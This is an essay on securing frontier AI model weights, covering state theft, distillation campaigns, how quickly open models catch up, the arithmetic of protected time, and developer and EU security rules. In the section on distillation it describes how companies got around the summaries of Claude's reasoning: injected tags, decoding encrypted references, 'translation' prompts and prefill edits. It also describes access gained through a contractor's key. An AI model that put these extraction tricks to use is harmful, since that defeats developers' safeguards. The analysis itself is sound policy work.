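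To deal with both, he proposes keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He does not mention protecting American weights from theft, although theft bears directly on the danger he ranks first. Stealing a model's weights would help China more than distillation, because it would bring China level with America, at least for a while. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies China could run, but a few servers are enough to run one.

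Withholding American weights can therefore help with Amodei's main concern, but only if developers protect them at SL4 or above. At SL3, withholding mostly helps with his secondary concern. Someone who ranks the dangers as he does should worry much more about the gap between SL3 and SL4 than someone who mainly fears criminals. Publishing the weights would still help China, because it would turn a probable theft into a certain transfer and China would not have to use any of its best hackers' time.

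### Securing the weights instead

Aschenbrenner accepts nearly everything Andreessen said about American security and quotes the Swiss cheese remark at length. But he concludes that developers must secure their models, because otherwise they are "just building AGI for the CCP", meaning that human-level AI would go straight to the Chinese Communist Party.

Aschenbrenner and the advocates of release also disagree about whether developers can secure their weights against states soon enough and without giving up too much. Zuckerberg and Muffett treat the chance of theft as more or less fixed, so a developer can only decide whether everyone else should have the model too. Aschenbrenner thinks the developer can reduce that chance. If he is right, the argument for publishing leaves out the option of improving security, and the weakness of present security is a reason to take that option.

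He is optimistic partly because trading firms keep their secrets, even though an employee could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. He also thinks that only a few dozen people at a developer need to know the key details of a given research breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. For weights, he calls for measures much like those of SL5, with government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also looks at how the US could secure a national AI project and warns that it would not be easy. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former state hackers.

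The trading firms are weak evidence that AI companies could keep secrets from a state, because the firms mostly have to guard against competitors, not an intelligence service that can break into offices and blackmail staff. They are better evidence that AI companies could do much more against ordinary espionage, which is the first step Aschenbrenner recommends. In 2024 he believed that China was not yet making its greatest effort to steal from AI companies, and that they therefore only had to improve faster than the spies did.

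Aschenbrenner also answers the claim that America can stay ahead by moving faster. He thinks China may be able to build data centres faster than America, in which case equal models might be enough for it to win. Zuckerberg's complaint in his 2026 essay that China builds power plants and other infrastructure much faster makes this more plausible. Even if America stayed slightly ahead, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make very powerful systems safe, whereas a lead of one or two years might leave enough.

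Tighter security also slows development. Aschenbrenner uses a 10% slowdown as an example and argues that America would be better off making 90% as much progress and keeping it secret than making full progress and having it all stolen. He thinks companies can only solve this problem together, because a single company has little reason to accept the slowdown if its competitors do not. The Apollo Research employee thinks many people underestimate how much security hinders work, especially safety research, since much of the most promising work requires broad access to the strongest models. The post nevertheless calls this a minimal price for anyone developing technology that could cause extreme harm.

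Aschenbrenner takes a historical example from the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His fellow physicist Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret, and he reluctantly agreed. A few months later Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg, got a wrong figure and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no published result to check this against and turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project.

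Historians disagree about how much difference this made, and one measurement is much easier to hide than a model running on thousands of servers. But the bomb project as a whole shows why it matters whom a secret is being kept from. The Americans kept important results from Germany even though Soviet spies stole from Los Alamos, so the Soviet thefts did not mean that the Americans had nothing to gain from secrecy.

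Publishing is also harder to undo than a decision to withhold. A developer at SL3 that withholds a model may have it stolen next year, or may reach SL4 before anyone steals it. If the developer publishes the model, later improvements in security cannot protect it. This is a reason to withhold a dangerous model even when it is unclear who is right about future security, though the reason weakens the longer the developer stays at SL3.

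In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan doubts that better security is desirable. He argues that nobody would have much reason to pay for training a model if anyone could steal it. But if theft were impossible, the first country or company to build human-level AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would race to be first. Jordan therefore suspects that improving security encourages the race, though he grants that the case for security is much stronger if the main worry is misuse. He is puzzled that investors gave OpenAI $40 billion even though states could almost certainly steal its models.

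Banerjee's list suggests that leaving weights open to theft by states would do little to slow developers down. Investors expect to earn money from customers, and a state with a secret copy can't offer those customers a cheaper service, so developers already have a strong incentive to race at today's level of security. Theft that ended in publication would hurt their business far more, because any company with enough servers could then sell access to the same model.

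## How long withholding protects: theft, distillation and catch-up

Even if nobody steals a developer's weights, withholding them works only for a while, because other developers keep improving their models and some publish the results. In a RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of dangerous AI but may not contain it permanently.

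Withholding a model's weights keeps an ability from a given group for a limited period, called the protected time. This can't be longer than the catch-up time, which is how long it takes until someone else openly releases an equally capable model. A theft or leak can end the protection sooner. Distillation and stolen training methods shorten the catch-up time by helping competitors build an equal model faster. People can also get past a developer's access controls and use a model without having a copy of it.

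### How far open models trail closed ones

The latest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, he found the first date when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

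On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

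Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks each model can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Models can score higher on public tests because developers tune for them or because the questions get into the training data, so private tests may better indicate how models handle unfamiliar work.

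Open developers can take a long time to match a particular closed model, even when their own models lag only briefly at release. OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, no open model equalled it until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months later. Yet Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind the closed models of its time. The two figures come from different tests, and the first measures the time taken to match one model, while the second measures the lag behind closed models at release. Open developers were slow to match GPT-3.5 Turbo but then surpassed it. They were faster with GPT-4o, which DeepSeek V3 roughly matched after seven months.

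All these lags are measured from the day a closed model became available to the public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before anyone sells an equal one, and open developers need another four months to match it, they catch up seven months after the internal use began.

A general score can also be a poor measure of a dangerous ability. Mozilla notes that testers score Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks, so an older model answers some of the questions. An open model that matches Fable 5's score may therefore still be worse at hacking than the unfiltered weights. The blogger at ai.rud.is considers GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, as capable as Mythos 5, but only as an opinion.

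There is firmer evidence that GLM 5.3 is dangerous enough to matter. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Withholding another model can no longer keep this ability from anyone with the hardware to run GLM 5.3.

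### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", as Just Security explains. The distiller saves the teacher's answers, removes the bad ones and trains the student to produce the rest. The student can also practice on its own attempts, which the teacher grades.

The reasoning before a final answer is often more valuable than the answer itself, because it contains the steps a student model needs to learn to reach a good solution. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the raw text, along with an encrypted reference that lets Anthropic's servers look up the original later in the conversation.

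Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes how Chinese companies got around this. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another company had Claude "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. One company ran more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

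Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies mostly reached it through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys. Some companies bought saved conversations from resellers. Moonshot also secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This gave Moonshot realistic prompts for free, some containing confidential material from Chinese state companies and from a user probably linked to the Chinese army.

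### The scale of the campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns it reported in September were much larger. This table gives Anthropic's counts and the resulting daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
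| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models. DeepSeek's total looks small, but it averaged about half as many exchanges a day as Alibaba.

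The US government made similar accusations the same month. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

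The agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. That estimate must be either cautious or very loose, because Alibaba's exchanges with Claude alone would come to 151 billion tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each.

China rejects the charge. In April, its embassy called similar claims by the White House "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. In September, Alibaba did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about Anthropic's figures. Anthropic uses its own records to attribute the traffic to particular companies, and it has a commercial interest in restrictions on its competitors. But the agencies' list overlaps heavily with Anthropic's, and the agencies also cover other American developers' models.

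It is harder to tell how much the student models gained. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Senate testimony in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said distillation clearly helps Chinese developers, but she thought several other factors were at least as important. She said Chinese engineers are innovative, and American companies are also vulnerable to hacking and to insiders who could take their research, training data or hardware designs.

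The number of exchanges can't settle this, since a company may collect far more data than it can use. Blocking distillation would lengthen the catch-up time considerably if the agencies are right, but if Toner is right, Chinese developers would still be close behind.

### How well the defences work

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report sets a fairly low bar for a successful distillation attack: the attacker needs roughly 10,000 transcripts, and a model trained on them must do noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology. By then, Anthropic had two main defences. It summarised Claude's reasoning, and it used a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to shorten and paraphrase remarks of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude makes between actions when it works as an agent. Those remarks can reveal much of the same reasoning.

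To test these defences, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts of real use. The defences clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. At that time they covered only Fable 5, and a bug weakened them on one access route for a few days after launch.

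With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began blocking new accounts on its developer interface from editing the messages before Claude's reasoning, a common trick for extracting that reasoning. On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

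That is a large improvement, but a distiller may still get enough. If Alibaba's campaign had been 99% smaller, it would still have collected 1.5 million exchanges, or 150 times the number of transcripts in Anthropic's definition. The comparison is rough, because one transcript can contain many exchanges. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so if distillers have learned to hide better, its defences would look more effective than they are.

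Some distillers who are blocked from one model will move to another. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Zhipu mostly used Opus 4.6 to grade the other model's answers. If a competitor's model is nearly as good and easier to distil, a developer that protects its own newest model may therefore not lengthen the catch-up time much.

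Blocking only dangerous topics doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The student model seems to learn to reason better in general, which is also useful for an attack.

### What a distilled copy lacks

A thief who steals a model's weights has the same model as its developer and can use it immediately. A distiller has to train a separate model to imitate the original, which takes time and computing power. The imitation learns best what the answers collected from the original cover, and may do worse elsewhere.

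Distillation also captures only the answers the hosted model gives. The weights of Fable 5 contain all the hacking skills of Mythos 5, but a distiller who asks Fable 5 about hacking gets answers from an older model. Nobody outside the company can query an internal model, so outsiders can't distill it. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Limiting access therefore protects a model against distillation, even when its weights are poorly secured.

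In some respects, though, distillation is the greater danger. A distilled model may never have learned to refuse requests that a stolen model would refuse until its new owner fine-tuned the refusals away. A government has good reasons to keep a stolen copy secret and might do so for years, but a company that releases a distilled model gives the copied abilities to everyone, and several of the accused companies publish their weights. For a developer mainly worried about criminals, distillation followed by open release may end protected time well before any theft does.

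### Stolen methods

A competitor can also catch up faster by learning how a developer trains its models. RAND calls such knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect an insight, since an engineer can remember it and use it at another company.

Stolen insights can be more useful than stolen weights in the long run, although they don't give the thief a working model. Suppose a competitor needs eight months on its own chips to train an equal model. If it steals a method that halves the computing required, it needs only four. It can use the method again for its next model, while stolen weights become outdated once the original developer builds a better model. A competitor with few chips would gain more from the method than one with plenty, which may spend most of its time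 on other parts of the work.

Protecting insights is also awkward because researchers need to discuss them. In their July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose measures that affect remote work, travel and communication, some of which might take years to prepare and need government support. They leave each organisation to decide which insights to protect by weighing an insight's value and potential for misuse against the drawbacks of keeping it secret. A developer would presumably protect a method that greatly speeds up training before protecting a small improvement that others are likely to find within months.

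### Use without the weights

The Mythos Preview incident of April 2026 shows how quickly outsiders can reach a restricted model without stealing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, and had used it regularly since. They got in through a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

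This appears to be the incident already described, in which contractors obtained an access key that worked for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, the incident exposed no customer data.

Protected time against this group was therefore zero days, but the harm seems to have been slight. According to Bloomberg's source, the group wasn't using the model for cybersecurity, and Anthropic could cut off its access. Two weeks might still have been enough time to distill the model. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in that time takes about 700 a day, far fewer than in the campaigns against Claude, though nobody has reported that the group did anything like this.

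People with permission to use a model can also get more out of it than the developer intends. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had some 133 million exchanges with its models. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

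### Expected protected time

A simple calculation shows how theft and catch-up interact. Suppose thieves succeed at a constant average rate of *k* times a year, and an equal open-weight model appears after *T* years. The chance that nobody has stolen the weights after *t* years is e<sup>−*kt*</sup>. Adding up this chance over the whole catch-up time gives the expected protected time in years:

(1 − e<sup>−*kT*</sup>) / *k*

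The theft rates in this table are assumptions for illustration, not estimates. A rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance of theft within a year, and a rate of 2 means an 86% chance.

| Catch-up time | Expected protected time at *k* = 0.5 | Expected protected time at *k* = 2 | Gain from the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 months | 2.4 months | About 2 weeks |
| 6 months | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 1.5 months |
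| 2 years | 15.2 months | 5.9 months | 9.3 months |

Security matters more the longer the developer's lead. With a lead of three months, close to Raschka's latest figure, even a large improvement in security adds only about two weeks of protection, because a comparable open model usually comes out before anyone steals the weights. With a lead of two years, the same improvement adds more than nine months.

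A long lead also adds little protection when security is poor. At a theft rate of 2 per year, extending the lead from six months to two years adds only 2.1 months of protected time, and no lead could raise the average above six months. At a rate of 0.5, the same extension adds almost ten months. If spies learn a developer's methods and cut its lead from two years to one, expected protected time falls by 5.7 months at the lower theft rate but by only 0.7 months at the higher one. A developer therefore has more reason to protect its research when its weights are well secured.

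### A separate rate for each group

No single theft rate describes everyone a developer wants to keep out. Suppose the developer's lead is two years, a capable state steals weights at a rate of 2 per year, and a criminal group steals them at a rate of 0.05 per year. Withholding then keeps the model from the state for 5.9 months on average and from the criminals for 22.8. Applying the average of the two rates to both would give 10.2 months, which is far too long for the state and far too short for the criminals.

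The rates are linked if thieves pass on what they steal. If there is a 10% chance that the state immediately gives its copy to the criminal group, the group's rate rises from 0.05 to 0.25 and the expected protected time against the group falls to 18.9 months, which is still more than three quarters of the lead.

Catch-up time can also differ between groups. The Chinese government may be able to use a domestic model that its developer has not published, so its wait may be shorter than the public's. A small criminal group may have to wait longer, because it cannot use an open model of Kimi's size until it can rent enough hardware or find a company that will host the model without asking how the group will use it.

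### What the calculation leaves out

The theft rate is unlikely to be constant. A standard state operation can take up to a year on RAND's scale. If a state needed a full year to prepare and then succeeded at a rate of 2 per year, a six-month lead would be fully protected from it, and a two-year lead would give 17.2 months of protected time instead of 5.9. But a state that already had spies with access to the weights might take them in the first week.

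The theft rate probably also rises with the value of the model. Suppose a model with a six-month lead attracts thieves who succeed at a rate of 0.5 per year, while one with a two-year lead attracts better thieves who succeed at a rate of 2 per year. The lead is four times as long, but expected protected time rises only from 5.3 months to 5.9. To benefit much from the longer lead, the developer would also have to improve its security. Defences against distillation could cause a similar problem, since they lengthen the lead but also make theft more attractive.

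If a state secretly steals a model's weights, withholding them no longer delays that state. Everyone else still has to wait for an open model, so the developer may be right to keep withholding the weights. But the developer won't know about the theft, and may wrongly assume that defenders still have months to prepare for attacks by that state. It also can't count undiscovered thefts when estimating how often its weights are stolen.

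The formula also counts only complete copies. Under it, the weights count as safe even while members of a forum are using the model through a contractor's key, or a competitor is training on millions of its answers. One could add separate rates for these losses, but they would have to count for less than a complete copy, because the developer can cancel a key and a distilled model is only an imitation.

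Finally, the value of each month of delay depends on what people do with it. If a developer gives software makers early access to a model that finds security flaws, the software makers can fix many of the worst flaws within six months, leaving less to exploit for attackers who later get an equally capable model. Six months would help much less against a model that makes it easier to create a dangerous virus, because vaccines, as Amodei points out, take years to protect people.

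## Security requirements in developers' frameworks and in law

Leading AI companies accept in principle that more dangerous models need better security. Each has published a framework that names dangerous abilities and describes what the company will do when a model acquires one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, decides when a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the text. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws that address weight security, but none requires a particular RAND security level.

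### Which abilities trigger which protection

| Framework | Ability | Protection for the weights | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | No stage given |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantial help with such weapons or with cyberattacks | About SL2 | During development, before a model reaches the threshold |
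| | Greatly accelerating AI research | About SL3 | The same |
| | Fully automating AI research | About SL4 | The same |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology, hacking or AI research | OpenAI's own "High" controls | Before release |
| | "Critical" ability in the same fields | Not yet defined | During development |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack | Access for a core research team only, with protection against theft | Before release |
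| | Making a catastrophic attack possible that otherwise would not be | Access for a few experts only, and a halt to development | During development |

Google DeepMind is the only one of the four to attach RAND levels to its own thresholds. Its highest levels are for models that can do AI research, because society might struggle to keep up with the pace of AI development if such abilities spread uncontrolled (Google DeepMind, February 2025). Its minimum for a model that helps with weapons, SL2, seems low, since it should stop a lone professional hacker but not a crime syndicate, though Google says its actual security may exceed these minimums. The latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes its new "Security Level 2+" standard but criticises the framework for still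 relying on the company's own judgment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and as Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one. OpenAI had not worked out what security a Critical model would need, so the framework requires the company to halt development of such a model until it has. This threshold caused Astra's delay in August 2026.

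Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, a dangerous ability should prevent a model's publication, among other things, which makes sense because Meta was then publishing its best weights. The framework commits Meta to protecting a Critical model from theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, so Meta could keep this commitment without reaching SL4 if it found SL4 too expensive.

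When a duty begins matters more for security than for other safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about viruses is not needed until customers can use the model, but a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. A duty that begins at release does not cover the preceding months of internal use, when a stolen copy would give the thief the longest lead.

### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

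Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risks acceptable. If a model was about to become dangerous and the security was not ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it was planning for the ASL-3 standard. They included temporary rather than standing access to the weights, sweeps of its offices for listening devices, and fake model weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder accessed them. In March 2025 it added thresholds above those for ASL-3. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for instance, would need ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states.

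Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this step as anticipatory, because new models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold. Eight days earlier, the company had narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state.

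Anthropic gave two reasons in the policy's changelog. The main danger at this level was that many people would get help with chemical or biological weapons, which Anthropic thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also wrote that few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

The second reason is weak because even a few thieves could give the model to many people. A single employee of a Mistral customer leaked the company's "miqu" model onto the internet. If an Anthropic engineer had posted the weights of Opus 4, anyone with enough hardware could have run the model without safeguards, which the standard was meant to prevent. The first reason is better, because a jailbreak takes no inside access and can spread as quickly as a torrent. But that shows only that jailbreaks deserved more of the company's attention,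 not that the standard should exclude insiders.

### What version 3 requires

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some requirements, including SL4, into recommendations for the industry, but did not lower any existing protections.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thinks all companies should do.

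| When a model can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better ones | Precautions against opportunistic theft, and a strong argument that small teams could not use stolen weights for a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
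| Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Research projects on extreme security, and records of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic introduces the recommendations by saying that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It would adjust the recommended security level to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety agreement. Parties to such an agreement would not have to guard against theft by one another, so American developers could presumably manage with less than SL4 if China joined one and kept to it.

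The firm duties in Anthropic's policy are mostly procedural. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the report. It must also maintain a roadmap of safety goals, but these goals are "not hard commitments" under the policy.

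In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has built or will soon build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards before it continues. Neither promise applies when several companies are close in capability and some have weak safeguards, which is roughly the situation in December 2026. The policy says Anthropic would still strongly consider a pause in that case, but it leaves the decision to the company.

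In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. That is fair, but Anthropic still promises to keep its security at ASL-3 or better. Outsiders can hold it to that minimum, although the minimum does not cover attacks by states.

### A threshold reached before the security

The difference between the old policy and the new one soon mattered, because on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold by itself.

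The policy sets the threshold at twice the normal rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Progress of this kind multiplies, so doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, a ninefold gain, while a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner writes that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times the normal rate, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

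Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to have protection against theft by states or pause if it had made a similar finding about a model. Anthropic said in August that it did not have such protection. Version 3 lets it continue while it works through its list of plans.

Anthropic reports that some of that work is finished. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October the company had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and measured how much the security would reduce productivity. It had paid less attention to physical security. In May, Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a system that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, which helps against tampering with a model but not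 against copying it.

The larger goal is a long list of ordinary improvements across the company's systems. In its May 2026 roadmap, Anthropic aimed to complete a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027. It thought research automation might arrive as soon as early 2027 and expected to have met most of its goals by then. The threshold came in November 2026, almost eight months before the target date for the security work. A prototype protects only the copies that run inside it, so completing a research project on extreme security would still leave the company far from having that level of security.

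### When rivals' security matters

Companies give two reasons for not promising strict security unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to build defences while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on leading models. In its February 2025 post, Google DeepMind called security a collective-action problem, because one company's measures are worth much less to society if the rest of the field does not adopt them.

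The second reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and a state has an 80% chance of stealing each. If the attempts are independent, the state has a 96% chance of getting at least one. If one developer spends heavily and reduces the chance of its own model being stolen to 15%, the state's overall chance falls only to 83%, because it can still try to steal the other model. If both developers made the same effort, it would fall to 28%. With five such developers, the same improvement by one would reduce the state's chance from 99.97% to 99.86%, which would hardly justify a slowdown.

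If only one developer has the model, however, the same improvement reduces the state's chance of getting it from 80% to 15%. The rivals' poor security makes no difference because they have nothing equivalent to steal. The argument is therefore weakest for the company in the lead. Anthropic accepts this in its appendix, but only where it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Even a lead of a few months weakens the argument, especially for an internal model that is good at AI research, since a state that stole it would gain the same lead.

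The argument also assumes that the attacker could steal the rivals' models. That is plausible for a leading intelligence service, but much less so for criminals. Suppose a criminal group has a 5% chance of stealing a model from each of two developers, which gives it about a 10% chance of getting at least one. If one developer lets its security weaken until the group's chance against it is 40%, the overall chance rises to 43%. The careful developer can do nothing about this increase, but the careless one has caused almost all of the danger and could remove it alone. Rivals' exposure can therefore excuse a developer for not reaching SL4 by itself, but not for falling short of SL3.

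A developer whose model is unusually good at hacking or biology may be the only source of that ability, even when competitors' models match its scores on general benchmarks.

Anthropic's argument about delay depends on how much time security takes. Physically limiting outgoing data or giving fewer people access may slow research without stopping it. Reaching SL4 before training the next model could take years, and a company that waited that long would fall behind. The risk of delay is therefore a good reason to refuse an unconditional promise to pause, but it has little bearing on the many measures a company can take while it keeps working.

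Anthropic has since shown that it can accept some delay on its own. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it was holding back its latest model for six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes it as a delay to training of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve its classifiers against misuse and its monitoring of the model, not its protection against spies. State-level security would also take much longer than six weeks.

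Amodei (2026) thinks such steps affect competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This may work less well for weight security, because outsiders can hardly see it and researchers may prefer an employer that puts fewer limits on their access to models.

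### The EU code and its exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to all developers in the EU market, so it avoids much of the problem with rivals. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to fine companies that break these rules.

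A code of practice from July 2025 sets out what "adequate" means. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

Signatories to the code commit to a security goal that names the attackers they intend to resist, which must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The first two groups correspond roughly to SL3. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, by contrast, largely leaves out insiders. The code does not mention states, but a developer that has publicly predicted attacks by states would struggle to argue that it did not expect them. The duty applies throughout the model's life, including training, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

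The code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Read literally, the commitment still applies to a model that only equals the best open one.

The reasoning is the same as for protected time. A thief who could download a better open model has little reason to steal a weaker one, and could do little additional harm with it. Requiring the developer to guard the weaker model would cost money and do little to protect anyone. The exemption mostly helps smaller companies, but a leading developer's older models also qualify once open models surpass them.

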